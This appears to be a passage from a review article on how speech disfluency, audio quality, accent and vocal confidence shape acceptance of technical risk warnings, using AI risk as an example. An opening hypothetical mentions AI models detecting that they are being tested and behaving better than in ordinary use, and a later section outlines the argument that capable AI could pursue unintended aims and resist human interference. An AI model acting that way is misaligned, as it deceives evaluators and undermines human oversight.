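# How delivery style and perceived speaker traits shape acceptance of technical risk warnings

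## What a warning asks of its audience

A technical risk warning is a claim that a technology or system may cause serious harm, based on reasoning that most of its audience cannot check. Examples include warnings about dams, reactor designs, new drugs and advanced artificial intelligence. People who cannot check the reasoning judge the warning partly by who gives it and how. Aristotle treated the speaker's authority and credibility as a means of persuasion, and in the mid-twentieth century psychologists at Yale University began to study systematically how speakers' traits, including expertise and trustworthiness, affect persuasion.

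Suppose a researcher tells a public meeting that safety tests of the newest AI models prove less than they appear to, because a model can detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The audience includes a hospital nurse and a software engineer who trains such models. The engineer can ask which signs the model detected, whether its behaviour changed once the testers removed them, and whether a more ordinary explanation fits the same records. The nurse can understand the claim but cannot check whether it is true. She can judge whether the account is consistent, but otherwise she has to rely on the speaker's job title, apparent honesty and fluency, what the speaker might gain, and how other people in the room react. The engineer relies on some of these cues too, since he did not run the tests and has to trust that the records are genuine.

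### Five kinds of acceptance

Delivery style is how someone speaks or words a message, apart from what it claims. Perceived speaker traits are the qualities an audience attributes to the speaker, such as expertise, honesty or likeability, whether or not the speaker has them. A messenger effect is the difference in acceptance when the same message comes from different speakers. If a nurse believes a professor and doubts a chief executive, but the two gave different reasons, nobody can tell whether she responded to the person or to the reasons. Experimenters therefore keep the text the same and change only the name, face, voice or label that goes with it.

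"Acceptance" can mean at least five outcomes. A listener may rate the speaker as credible, understand the warning, believe it, feel concerned, and support or take some action. These outcomes can easily diverge. The nurse may find the researcher impressive but forget the argument by the next morning. She may understand the warning and think it false. She may believe it but feel no concern because she expects engineers to fix the problem in time, or feel very concerned but do nothing because she sees nothing she could do. Many studies of delivery measure only the first outcome by having participants watch a speaker and rate the speaker's competence or trustworthiness, so a higher score doesn't establish that anyone believed the claim.

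Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, cite earlier research on health campaigns in which ratings of a message as credible and understandable sometimes had no significant association with people's beliefs about a risk, their attitudes or their intentions. Ratings of the message's effect on the reader ("This message makes me concerned about the health effects of vaping") were much more closely associated with those outcomes.

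Their own experiment is a small, clean example of a messenger effect. They gave 142 young adults 30 short messages against vaping, half of them tweets by people and half written by a language model. One group saw a truthful source label on each message and the other saw none. On a five-point scale, the AI messages averaged 4.31 without labels and 4.23 with them, while the human messages averaged 4.18 without labels and 4.21 with them. The labels narrowed the AI messages' lead by a statistically significant amount, though neither shift was significant alone. When participants ranked the messages from best to worst, the labels made no significant difference, so whether the source mattered depended on the task.

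### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, experiments had found that expert speakers sometimes persuaded people better than non-experts, sometimes equally well, and sometimes worse. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model to explain conflicting results like these. They argued that elaboration, which is how much an audience thinks about the arguments themselves, determines what kind of thing will persuade it.

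Listeners need both motivation and ability to think carefully about a message. Motivation comes most often from expecting the matter to affect their own lives. Ability depends on background knowledge, time, freedom from distraction, and language plain enough to follow. When listeners have both, they take the central route, which means they think through the arguments and respond to them mentally. Strong arguments then prompt mostly favourable thoughts and move listeners towards the speaker's position, while weak ones prompt objections and either leave their views unchanged or move them further away.

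If people lack the motive or the ability to weigh the arguments, they take the peripheral route. They rely instead on an easily noticed cue and a rule of thumb, such as that experts are generally right or that likeable people are worth agreeing with. Elaboration is a matter of degree, so most real listening falls between the central and peripheral extremes. Petty and Cacioppo also held that opinions formed by the central route last longer and guide behaviour more, which matters when a warning is meant to lead to action.

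Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman ran the classic test in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). Undergraduates heard a case for a compulsory final examination in their main subject, which most of them opposed. Some learned that the university might introduce it the following year, others that it would come in ten years, after they had left. Some heard strong arguments and others weak ones, attributed either to a national commission on higher education or to a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the examination responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left by then responded mainly to the source.

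The design uses both strong and weak arguments to measure elaboration, or how much people think about a message. People who are thinking about it should respond quite differently to good and bad reasons, while people who are not should respond to both in much the same way.

A communicator's likeability also matters mainly to readers who have no stake in the issue. Chaiken (1980) found that readers with a stake changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading fewer, and that likeability made no difference to them. Readers without a stake were swayed by likeability but not by the number of arguments. In a second experiment, readers without a stake moved significantly more after one argument from a likeable communicator than after five from an unlikeable one, while readers with a stake leaned slightly the other way. *Central and Peripheral Routes* (Petty, Cacioppo and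 Schumann, 1983) reports the same pattern for advertisements, with celebrity endorsers in place of likeable communicators.

*Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* (2022) explains in its review of this research that a speaker's traits can bias how people process arguments, even when they are motivated and able to think carefully. The engineer at the public meeting may study the researcher's graph closely and see a clear trend if he respects the researcher, or noise if he thinks the researcher is seeking publicity. This bias can have the most effect when the evidence is ambiguous, because a plainly strong or weak argument is harder to interpret in two ways.

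These experiments varied how much people cared and used arguments that any student could follow. This limits how well they apply to technical warnings, which audiences often lack the ability to evaluate. Research on jurors is closer to that situation, because jurors have every reason to pay attention but often cannot judge the science. *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* (2025) lists conditions under which jurors rely on their impression of the witness, including when they cannot understand the content and jargon-rich language, have no strong prior attitude, or have no personal stake.

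For a lay audience, the model's main prediction is that speaker traits and delivery will matter a lot even when people care a great deal. The nurse's worry motivates her to think hard about the warning, but she lacks the training to check it. For a technical audience, the arguments should matter more, and a famous speaker with a poor argument should be less persuasive, since these listeners will notice that it is poor. Cues should still affect their judgment where the evidence is unclear, which is often the case with AI risk because the warnings concern systems that nobody has built yet.

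Some psychologists reject the division into two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued that people treat facts about the speaker and arguments in the message as evidence, and draw conclusions from both in the same way. In the classic experiments the source information was short and simple and the arguments were long, so the results might reflect how hard each was to process. This matters for warnings because some information about a speaker is hard to use. "She is a professor" takes no effort to understand, but weighing a speaker's record of past predictions does. Both theories lead to much the same forecast for a tired or untrained audience, which is that people will use whatever information is easiest to use.

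### How large is an effect?

Studies of speakers use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a common unit. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, where the standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

In a hypothetical study, listeners rate a speaker's credibility from 1 to 7. A fluent recording averages 5.00 and a halting one 4.51, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Dividing the difference of 0.49 by 1.4 gives an effect size of d = 0.35.

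An average difference of 0.35 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen listener in the better condition gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen listener in the other condition about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. This figure comes from subtracting the second listener's rating from the first's. The result averages 0.35 standard deviations, and because both ratings vary, its spread is √2, or about 1.41, standard deviations. Dividing 0.35 by 1.41 puts the average about 0.25 of that spread above zero, and on a normal, bell-shaped curve about 60% of cases then lie above zero. The same calculation gives 56% for d = 0.2, 64% for d = 0.5 and 71% for d = 0.8, the values that psychologists conventionally call small, medium and large.

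The vaping experiment shows how small a messenger effect can be. The drop in ratings for AI messages once they were labeled had a d of about 0.14, or 54% on this measure. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would require roughly 800 people in each group, and Lim and Schmälzle had about 70. Small studies of speakers can easily miss real effects, and the effects they do report are often overestimates.

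### The AI risk argument and a worried public

According to the AI risk argument, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. In its most common form, the argument begins with companies' attempts to build systems that outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work. Developers shape these systems' behaviour through training but cannot specify their aims directly, so a system may end up pursuing something its developers never intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a capable system would have reason to acquire resources and prevent interference. If it were capable enough, people might be unable to regain control. Critics dispute several of these steps, especially whether systems would form stable aims of this kind and whether people would fail to notice in time.

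The people who make the argument include researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped create the present technology. In 2023 they and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Campaign groups such as PauseAI call for a halt to the most advanced development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by the autumn of 2026 leaders of frontier AI companies were also calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one for fear of losing ground to China.

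The American audience for warnings about AI was already uneasy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that in September 2026 most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted development slowed but not stopped. At the end of that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), and that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults with a margin of error of 2.9 points, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

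These figures measure concern and support for action, but they give little idea of how many people understand or believe the AI risk argument. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in fifty could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and only 33% chose autonomous AI agents, the danger central to the argument.

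The polls also don't show which speakers, if any, caused the concern. Quinnipiac's September survey followed a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents, but 53% of Americans in it expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in the Quinnipiac University Poll of March (2026). Opinion has moved in both directions over a longer period. Gallup (2026) recorded 40% saying that AI does more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Company heads are among the most prominent people giving the warning, yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in them.

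Concern can also come from sources unrelated to any warning. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and when he talked about machines that kill people, he mentioned the film *Terminator*. To trace a change in opinion to a speaker, researchers have to randomly assign people to hear that speaker, a different one or none, and then compare their answers. Nearly three-quarters of the public is already concerned, so such an experiment has less room to find a rise in concern than a rise in belief, understanding or action.

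## Halting speech, poor sound and the ease of listening

Suppose the researcher at the public meeting says "um" before the most important finding, the loudspeakers echo, and the nurse at the back of the hall struggles to follow. Psychologists call all three "disfluency", although the "um" comes from the speaker, the echo comes from the equipment, and the struggle is something the listener feels.

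A speech disfluency is an interruption in the speaker's own speech, such as an "um", a repeated word, a restarted sentence or a long pause. Nearly everyone produces them. *Why Um Helps Auditory Word Recognition* estimates about six per 100 words of spontaneous speech, excluding silent hesitations. At 150 words a minute, an unscripted ten-minute talk would contain about 90. Radio broadcasters tend to cut them from interviews, so audiences may be used to experts who sound smoother than people do in person.

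Poor sound, such as echo, background noise or the tinny tone of a cheap laptop microphone, comes from the room or the equipment. People on a video call can see their own picture, but they usually can't hear how they sound to others.

Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to take in. An echo lowers it, and faint print, an unfamiliar accent or a muddled argument can too. Speech disfluencies do not always lower it, and an "um" can help listeners recognise the next word, possibly because the delay gives them time to prepare. A speaker can therefore sound hesitant without being harder to understand, which lets experimenters test why hesitation makes a claim less believable.

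### Effort or doubt?

According to the effort explanation, listeners notice that a message is hard to take in but mistake the reason. Bild, Redman and colleagues explain in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* (2021) that people usually blame the content they are concentrating on, even when the real cause is the print or the microphone. Blaming the content is often reasonable, because confused arguments are harder to follow than clear ones, but it can also lead people to doubt a statement that is merely hard to read. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were less likely to believe statements in colours that stood out poorly from the background.

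According to the inference explanation, listeners take hesitation as a sign that the speaker is unsure, and become less confident in the claim. Hesitation is somewhat informative, since people do say "um" and "uh" when they are unsure of an answer. *The Truth About Lying* cites earlier research on filled pauses like these as cues to a speaker's knowledge and certainty.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a sentence that is easy to hear but sounds unsure. Listeners should believe it as readily as any other clear sentence if only the effort of listening matters, but less readily if they infer that the speaker is unsure.

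Bibyk, Fazio and Watson found in *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences* (2020) that disfluencies in a sentence affected whether listeners judged it true. They then tested fluent sentences, some with a rising tone, as in a question, and others with a falling tone. The rising tone had a similar effect on truth judgements. It makes a statement sound uncertain but shouldn't make the words harder to catch, so the researchers suggested that listeners were reasoning about the speaker's certainty rather than reacting to the effort of listening.

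Both effects were confined to the sentences that contained the cue. If an "um" had led listeners to dismiss the speaker, every later claim would have suffered too. In a long warning, hesitating just before the central finding would probably do more harm than hesitating during the introductions.

Listeners can quickly take hesitation as a sign of lying. *Veritable Untruths* describes a game in which a recorded speaker names the object that hides some treasure, and players know that the speaker may be lying. When the speaker hesitated ("thee, uh, hat"), players clicked more often on the other object, and their eye movements showed that they began to doubt the speaker early. A listener who expects honesty might instead think the speaker was searching for the right word.

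People can also drop the inference when they have a better explanation for the hesitation. Listeners normally treat "uh" as a hint that an unusual word is coming. *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability* reviews work by Arnold, Hudson-Kam and Tanenhaus, who found that listeners stopped doing this when they believed the speaker had object agnosia, a condition that makes it hard to recognise objects. Hearing an "uh" takes the same effort whatever the listener believes about the speaker, so effort alone cannot explain the change.

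An experiment with silent pauses suggests the same. Houghton, Kato and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent consequences of disfluency in perception of native and non-native speech*, played trivia statements to 277 American listeners and inserted a 0.6-second pause into some of them. One group rated how smoothly the speakers talked, and tended to give lower ratings when a pause broke up a phrase. Another group rated whether the statements were true, and the pauses made almost no difference to their ratings. The experimenters had told all the listeners that the speakers were reading out statements supplied to them, so a pause was no evidence of what a speaker knew. However, the estimates are imprecise because the experiment used only four speakers, and silent pauses may affect listeners differently from "um".

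Confident body language doesn't seem to make up for halting speech. PsyPost's *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* describes an experiment in which an actress gave navigational information fluently or haltingly. As she spoke, she kept her hands still, drew objects in the air, or moved her hands in time with her speech. Her gestures did not offset the doubt that halting speech raised.

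### Listeners who argue back

Listeners have nothing to defend when the subject is trivia or treasure, but accepting a warning may require an engineer to doubt his own work. In an experiment on persuasion, 240 undergraduates watched a short video of a speaker who produced no, one or two speech disfluencies. The results were consistent with a causal chain in which disfluencies prompted viewers to think of more points in defence of their existing attitude, those thoughts lowered their ratings of the speaker's credibility, and lower credibility reduced their acceptance of the message.

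In this chain, viewers object to the message before they judge the halting speaker's competence, though one might expect the reverse. An earlier meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of many studies, had suggested that disfluency might affect competence ratings through an intermediate step. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, disfluency worked here less as a simple cue than as a bias in how viewers thought about the arguments.

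The evidence that disfluency matters is stronger than the evidence for the order of its effects. The experimenter controlled the disfluencies but only measured viewers' thoughts, credibility ratings and acceptance. These data can fit one order without ruling out another, such as viewers losing respect for the speaker and then thinking of objections. One or two disfluencies in a short video is also no more than normal for speech, so the experiment provides little evidence about a speaker who hesitates in every sentence.

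### When the microphone is at fault

Experiments on sound quality test the effort explanation more directly than experiments on "um" do, because an echo is no evidence of how sure a speaker is. If an echo lowers belief, listeners must either be blaming the speaker or the message for the effort of listening, or be missing some of the words.

Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz used material close to a technical warning, in which scientists explained their research to people who could not check it. For the first experiment in *Good Sound, Good Research* (2018), they took two conference talks from YouTube, one on engineering and one on physics, cut them to two or three minutes, and edited the sound. USC's *The soundness of science depends on the audio quality* (2018) reports that 97 people each watched one talk with good sound and the other with poor sound. Poor sound lowered their opinion of the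 talk, of the speaker's intelligence and likeability, and of how much the research mattered. Another 99 people heard radio interviews with a geneticist and a physicist, and they also rated the scientists and their research lower when the sound was poor. Judging research unimportant is closer to rejecting a claim than judging the speaker unintelligent, but people can find research unimportant and still believe it.

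Bild and colleagues, including Newman and Schwarz, tested whether sound quality affects how people judge courtroom witnesses. In their first experiment, 195 people heard two boys describe a visit to the doctor and a trip to the cinema, one with enhanced sound and the other with an echo. They rated the clear witness as more credible, reliable and trustworthy, by 4.07 to 3.72 on a five-point scale (d = 0.32 after excluding 38 people who could not describe what they had heard). In a second experiment, people remembered less of the echoing testimony (d = 0.44). They recognised 66% of its true details, compared with 72% for the clear testimony, and wrongly accepted 38% of false ones, compared with 32%.

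The third experiment measured judgements of guilt as well as opinions of the witnesses. Participants read about a driver who had hit a child outside a school, and rated the driver's guilt. They then heard a prosecution witness and a defence witness give the distance between the car and the child, one in clear sound and the other with an echo, and rated the guilt again. The clear witness earned higher ratings (d = 0.55), and judgements of guilt moved towards whichever side had the clear witness. Most of the change came from participants who heard the defence witness clearly and became less willing to blame the driver.

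Participants missing words is unlikely to explain this shift, because the researchers counted only the 118 who correctly reported both distances. But they left out 87 others, and people who remember both distances may listen differently from those who don't. Both teams also played each participant one good recording and one bad one, which makes the difference more noticeable than it would be to someone listening to a single podcast.

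Listeners may be able to correct for bad sound once they know it is the problem. Bild and colleagues note that difficulty of this kind usually affects judgement most when its source is subtle, and that people generally need someone to point the source out. They left later experiments to test whether pointing out poor sound works, and whether the reminder has to come at the moment of the disruption. If it does work, a chairperson who apologised for an echo would be helping the speaker.

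### A large effect and a smaller replication

Robert Walter-Terrill, Joan Danielle Ongchoco and Brian Scholl ran a much larger series of experiments at Yale University, published in 2025. According to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*, they recruited more than 5,100 people online. Each participant heard one recording, either clear or tinny, so nobody could compare the two. The speaker, a human or a computer voice, was applying for a job, looking for a romantic partner or describing a car accident. Listeners rated the tinny voices as less hireable, datable, credible and intelligent. Nadine Lavan, a psychologist who was not involved in the research, pointed out that real applicants rarely read from a script and real employers have more at stake and more to consider.

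For the job application, the effect on hiring was d = 0.35 with a human voice and d = 0.43 with a computer voice. If we compare two randomly chosen listeners, as in the previous section, these effects correspond to probabilities of about 60% and 62%. The effect on perceived intelligence was smaller, at d = 0.20.

*Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, December 2025) reports a repeat of the hiring experiments with the original recordings. Barnstone preregistered the study, filing the plan before collecting the data. Of the 248 participants, 217 remained after exclusions for inattention, unusual response times and poor comprehension. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the applicant with clear audio an average of 68.44 and the one with distorted audio 66.53. The difference (d = 0.14) was not statistically significant (p = 0.305), and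 the effect on perceived intelligence was smaller still (d = 0.07).

A non-significant result doesn't by itself contradict the original. The replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with its data, gives a better idea of how far it disagrees with the original. People assigned to the distorted sound were more likely to have also been assigned the human voice, which listeners much preferred, so the simple averages understated the gap. Barnstone's analysis weighted the human and computer voices equally, which widened the gap from about 1.9 points to about 3.2, with an interval from −2.95 to 9.39.

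To compare this with the original, the points have to become standard deviations. A gap of 3.2 points corresponds to d = 0.14, so one standard deviation is about 23 points:

lower limit: −2.95 ÷ 23 ≈ −0.13

upper limit: 9.39 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.41

The interval therefore includes the original effect for the human voice (0.35) and narrowly excludes the one for the computer voice (0.43). The original estimates also have margins of error. With about 600 people in each group, a result of 0.43 is compatible with true effects from roughly 0.32 to 0.54, and the lower part of that range falls inside Barnstone's interval. The replication is compatible with anything from no effect to one nearly as large as the Yale team reported.

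This uncertainty comes mainly from the study's small size. Barnstone planned for a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, but with 217 people the chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 was only about 73%. The average of the three hiring results, weighted by number of participants, is just under 0.4, though about nine-tenths of those participants come from the Yale experiments. Tinny sound probably lowers these ratings, but an independent study as large as the original is needed to settle by how much.

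Barnstone offers some reasons why the effect might really have been weaker. Listeners may have become used to poor sound on video calls since 2021, when the Yale team registered its experiments. They may also have reacted mainly to the type of voice, since they rated the human applicant at 74 and the computer one at 59 (d = 0.65). The second reason is less convincing because each participant heard only one voice and couldn't compare the two.

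The replication did find a clear difference in self-rated comprehension, which was 92.06 out of 100 among people who heard the distorted recording and 97.17 among those who heard the clear one (d = 0.63). The Yale team had described the distorted speech as fully comprehensible, and had asked some listeners to transcribe it as a check. A person may catch every word and still find listening a strain, so the two accounts are compatible. But if the distortion did make listening feel harder, the effort explanation implies that the applicant's ratings should have fallen too, and they barely did.

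This is harder to interpret because Barnstone excluded 18 people for unusually low comprehension scores. If most of them had heard the distorted recording, the analysis left out the listeners most troubled by the bad sound and would understate the hiring effect. Barnstone recommends rerunning the analysis with them included.

### Polished lecturers

A smooth delivery can also make listeners overestimate how much they have understood. In a 2013 experiment, Shana Carpenter and colleagues had students watch one of two videos of the same lecture. In one, the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke clearly. In the other, she hunched over a podium, stared at her notes and paused awkwardly. Students who saw the polished version believed they had learned more and rated the instructor as more effective, but they did no better on a test.

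These two videos differed in posture and eye contact as well as speech. Witherby and Carpenter varied only the speech in the first experiment of *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning* (2022). The 112 students watched slides for 22 minutes while an unseen instructor spoke the same script either confidently or with awkward pauses, frequent "um"s and occasional stumbles. Scores on a 20-question test did not differ, but students who heard the fluent version again thought they had learned more and rated the instructor as more effective. In a second experiment, poor picture quality affected neither the scores nor the ratings.

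Other studies have repeated the basic finding with longer lectures, different topics and different instructors. One is *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues. Witherby and Carpenter note one exception, a 2020 study by Wilford and colleagues. A polished talk may therefore leave the nurse at the public meeting sure that she understands why safety tests prove less than they appear to, even though she could explain why no better than if the speaker had stumbled.

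The lecture results seem to conflict with those of Bild and colleagues, whose participants remembered less when the sound was bad. One possible reason is that an echo blurs the words, while a hesitant lecturer's words remain clear. Another is that Witherby and Carpenter's students may have been more motivated to listen because they knew a test was coming. Bild and colleagues found that bad sound harmed memory most when it came first, before people knew about the memory test. But this is weaker evidence for the motivation explanation than it seems, because when the echoing testimony came first, people heard the clear testimony after they had learned to expect a test, and they might have remembered it better for that reason alone. Whether the explanation is right matters because people who hear a warning seldom expect to be tested on it.

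### Accent and stuttering

An accent can make speech harder to follow, and it can also suggest where the speaker comes from and trigger stereotypes. Accent is therefore the hardest case in which to separate listening effort from other causes, because a low rating for an accented speaker could come from that effort, from prejudice, or from both.

In a much-cited 2010 experiment, Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar found that people were less likely to believe trivia statements spoken in a foreign accent, even though the speakers were only reciting them. This seemed to support the effort explanation, but several later studies failed to find the effect. In one, Houghton and colleagues used the same 24 statements. Their listeners rated two native English speakers as clearly more fluent than two Japanese learners of English, but found the native speakers' statements no more believable. The researchers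 suggest that an accent may stop affecting belief once the speech is clear enough to understand. Their speakers may also have had milder accents than Lev-Ari and Keysar's.

Listeners seem to think better of a speaker who is easier to listen to. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, Rovetti, Sumantry and Russo (2023) played 112 students short sentences through white noise, half in a North American accent and half in a Mandarin accent. Students rated a speaker as warmer and more competent when listening took less effort, although effort and intelligibility accounted for only about 2% to 7% of the variation in those ratings. Accent made no overall difference to the ratings.

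The students also adapted quickly. Once they were used to the task, they found the Mandarin accent more effortful at first, but the difference disappeared after about ten sentences. A scientist with an unfamiliar accent might therefore take more effort to understand in a twenty-second news clip, but little extra effort over an hour's lecture. The experiment used simple, unconnected sentences, and listeners may take longer to adapt to an accent when the content is also difficult.

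Because these students rated both effort and competence, a good impression of the speaker might have made listening feel easier, as well as the reverse. Dragojevic and Giles, whose work Rovetti and colleagues review, avoided this problem by adding different levels of background noise to stories read in a native accent and a Punjabi one. Louder noise made the speakers harder to follow and lowered ratings of their competence, though not of their warmth. Listeners hold no stereotypes about background noise, so the effort of listening must have contributed to the lower competence ratings.

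Listeners' beliefs about accents affect how they judge speakers who are hard to understand. Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026), in *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*, had 192 people in Calgary, Canada, rate job applicants whose first language was English or Spanish. On 100-point scales, an applicant rated 10 points harder to understand scored about 4 points lower on employability. Accent strength had no reliable effect once the analysis accounted for ease of understanding.

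This appears to support the effort explanation, though effort mattered more to some listeners than to others. It was more strongly linked to employability ratings among listeners who believed that an accent reveals what a person is like and that speakers could change it if they chose. These listeners gave especially low ratings to applicants they found hard to understand. The difference was modest, explaining about 1% of the variation in ratings, and it came from an exploratory analysis of data collected for another purpose. Still, it suggests that two people can work equally hard to understand a speaker but hold the effort against that speaker to different degrees.

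Listeners who don't know that a speaker stutters could also mistake repeated sounds or stops in the middle of a word for uncertainty. The object agnosia experiment suggests that they might make allowances if they knew the cause, so a speaker might benefit from mentioning the stutter at the start, but that experiment did not involve stuttering. Therapists don't always try to make speech more fluent. Byrd, Coalson and Young (2022), in *Targeting Communication Effectiveness in Adults Who Stutter*, studied a 12-week programme that taught 11 adults general communication skills without trying to change their fluency.

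### Belief in a claim and opinions of the speaker

Only some of these experiments measured belief. Bibyk and colleagues and Houghton and colleagues asked whether statements were true, the players in *Veritable Untruths* showed their belief by where they clicked, and the 240 students reported whether they accepted a persuasive message. Bild and colleagues' third experiment measured belief through shifts in judgements of guilt. The Yale team, Barnstone, Rovetti and colleagues, and Teló and colleagues measured what listeners thought of a speaker. Newman and Schwarz also measured opinions of the research, and the lecture experiments also measured understanding. None of the experiments measured concern about a risk or willingness to act on it.

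The evidence that poor sound harms a speaker's image is broader than the evidence that it changes what listeners believe. Studies of "um" measure belief more directly, but they mostly use single sentences that listeners had little reason to care about. A listener who doubts one sentence may regain confidence in it when the speaker goes on to give a good reason.

None of these experiments used a warning about AI. Newman and Schwarz's science talks come closest in subject, but they lasted only two or three minutes, and viewers did not have to accept that anything dangerous might happen. The driving case resembles the public argument over AI risk because participants had to choose between two witnesses who disagreed and could not check the facts. Many debates about AI take place over video calls, and if the result carries over, an undecided audience may lean towards the expert whose audio is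 clearer.

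## Sounding sure and admitting doubt

A speaker can show confidence through voice, wording, and any stated probability or range, and these don't always match. The researcher at the public meeting might say loudly and steadily, "There is a one-in-ten chance that this ends in disaster." The voice and wording are confident, but the stated probability of disaster is low. A colleague might mumble, "I guess it's, you know, basically certain, isn't it?", which expresses near certainty hesitantly. Advice to "sound confident" or "be open about uncertainty" could refer to any of the three, and experiments have found different effects for each.

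### Loudness, pitch and speed

*Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021) reviews decades of research on how confidence sounds. Confident speakers talk louder and faster, use a lower pitch, and let their pitch fall at the end of a sentence. Listeners use the same features to judge how confident someone is.

In 1973 Scherer and colleagues had a drama student record a passage in a confident voice and in a doubtful one, and listeners heard the confident version as faster and more fluent. In 1985 Brown and colleagues had a speaker read a passage slowly, normally and fast, and ratings of the speaker's confidence rose steadily with speed.

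Researchers disagreed about why a fast talker might persuade people. In 1976, Miller and colleagues treated speed as a cue to credibility. Moore, Hausknecht and Thamodaran argued in 1986 that it changes how much listeners think about the message. Speed should help any speaker if it is only a cue, but if it leaves listeners less time to think, it should help a speaker with weak arguments, because the flaws go unnoticed, and hurt a speaker with strong ones. If the second explanation is right, a researcher with a good case for worrying about AI might do better to slow down.

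Most of this research used actors or altered one feature of a recording by computer. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, instead let ordinary people decide how to sound persuasive. In the first experiment, 24 people read the same favourable review of a television aloud twice, word for word, once normally and once to persuade a listener to buy it. Each of 713 listeners then heard one recording and rated the television on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.17 after a persuasive reading and 5.01 after a normal one (d = 0.15). Two further experiments, with about 1,100 listeners each, found effects of d = 0.18 and d = 0.28.

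Listeners resisted persuasive words when they noticed that someone was trying to persuade them, but they did not resist a persuasive voice. They liked the television less if they learned that its maker had paid the reviewer, or if the reviewer admitted wanting to convince them, but a persuasive voice helped just as much in those conditions as in the others. In the third experiment, the speakers wrote their own scripts, and some were told to be persuasive. Listeners noticed persuasive writing and persuasive voices about equally often, but only the voices changed their attitudes.

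Van Zant and Berger attribute this to how confident the speakers sounded. Listeners rated the persuasive voices as more confident, and those ratings statistically accounted for most of the change in attitudes. People seem to take a confident voice as a sign that the speaker believes what they say, and they don't find it insincere. They may give speakers the benefit of the doubt because it is hard to tell when a tone of voice is excessive.

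When trying to persuade, Van Zant and Berger's speakers became louder, varied their volume more, raised their pitch and talked slightly faster. Only the louder and more varied volume went with more favourable attitudes. A follow-up with clip-on microphones found the same changes in volume and pitch but no increase in speed, and the average rise in volume was only one decibel. The rise in pitch is odd, because listeners usually hear a higher pitch as less confident. In earlier experiments by Guyer and colleagues, lowering a speaker's pitch by computer made the speaker seem more confident and persuasive. People who want to persuade may therefore be changing their pitch in the wrong direction, although the higher pitch did Van Zant and Berger's speakers no measurable harm.

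Listeners who pay attention can still be swayed by a confident voice. Guyer and colleagues had some listeners memorise an eight-digit number while the recording played, and gave others a quiet room and a reason to take the task seriously. Both groups thought the lower voice sounded more confident. The distracted listeners seem to have agreed simply because the speaker sounded sure, while the attentive ones had more favourable thoughts about the arguments themselves. The engineer at the public meeting could therefore be swayed by a voice and still believe he was responding only to the evidence. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found a limit to this effect. Their attentive listeners thought better of a public-speaking course when a confident voice described it, but the voice made no difference to their opinion of a photography course, where it was not evidence that the course worked.

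In their last experiment, Van Zant and Berger measured something closer to action than attitudes towards a television. They had 1,313 people choose which of two short tasks to do. After a normal recording, 76% chose the task that the speaker recommended, and after a persuasive one, 81% did. But neither choice had a downside for them, whereas people who accept a warning about AI have to believe something they would rather not be true.

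### Hedges and "powerless" language

Speakers sound confident mostly by leaving out signs of doubt. William O'Barr studied courtroom transcripts and noticed that people of lower social status used more hesitations, tag questions (such as "isn't it?") and hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a claim (such as "I guess" or "kind of"). He called this "powerless" language. Several studies found that listeners rate people who talk this way as less intelligent, competent and credible, but early research did not find that they were less persuasive.

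In *Style Versus Substance* (2008), Sparks and Areni tested whether the effect depends on how long people have to think. They gave 118 business students a transcript of about 600 words in which a man recommended a computer scanner. Half the students had five minutes to read it, and half had 20 seconds. Some transcripts gave strong arguments (the scanner scans in 5 to 10 seconds and has a five-year warranty), and others gave weak ones (it scans in 5 to 10 minutes and has a 30-day warranty). Half of all the transcripts also contained 48 markers of powerless language.

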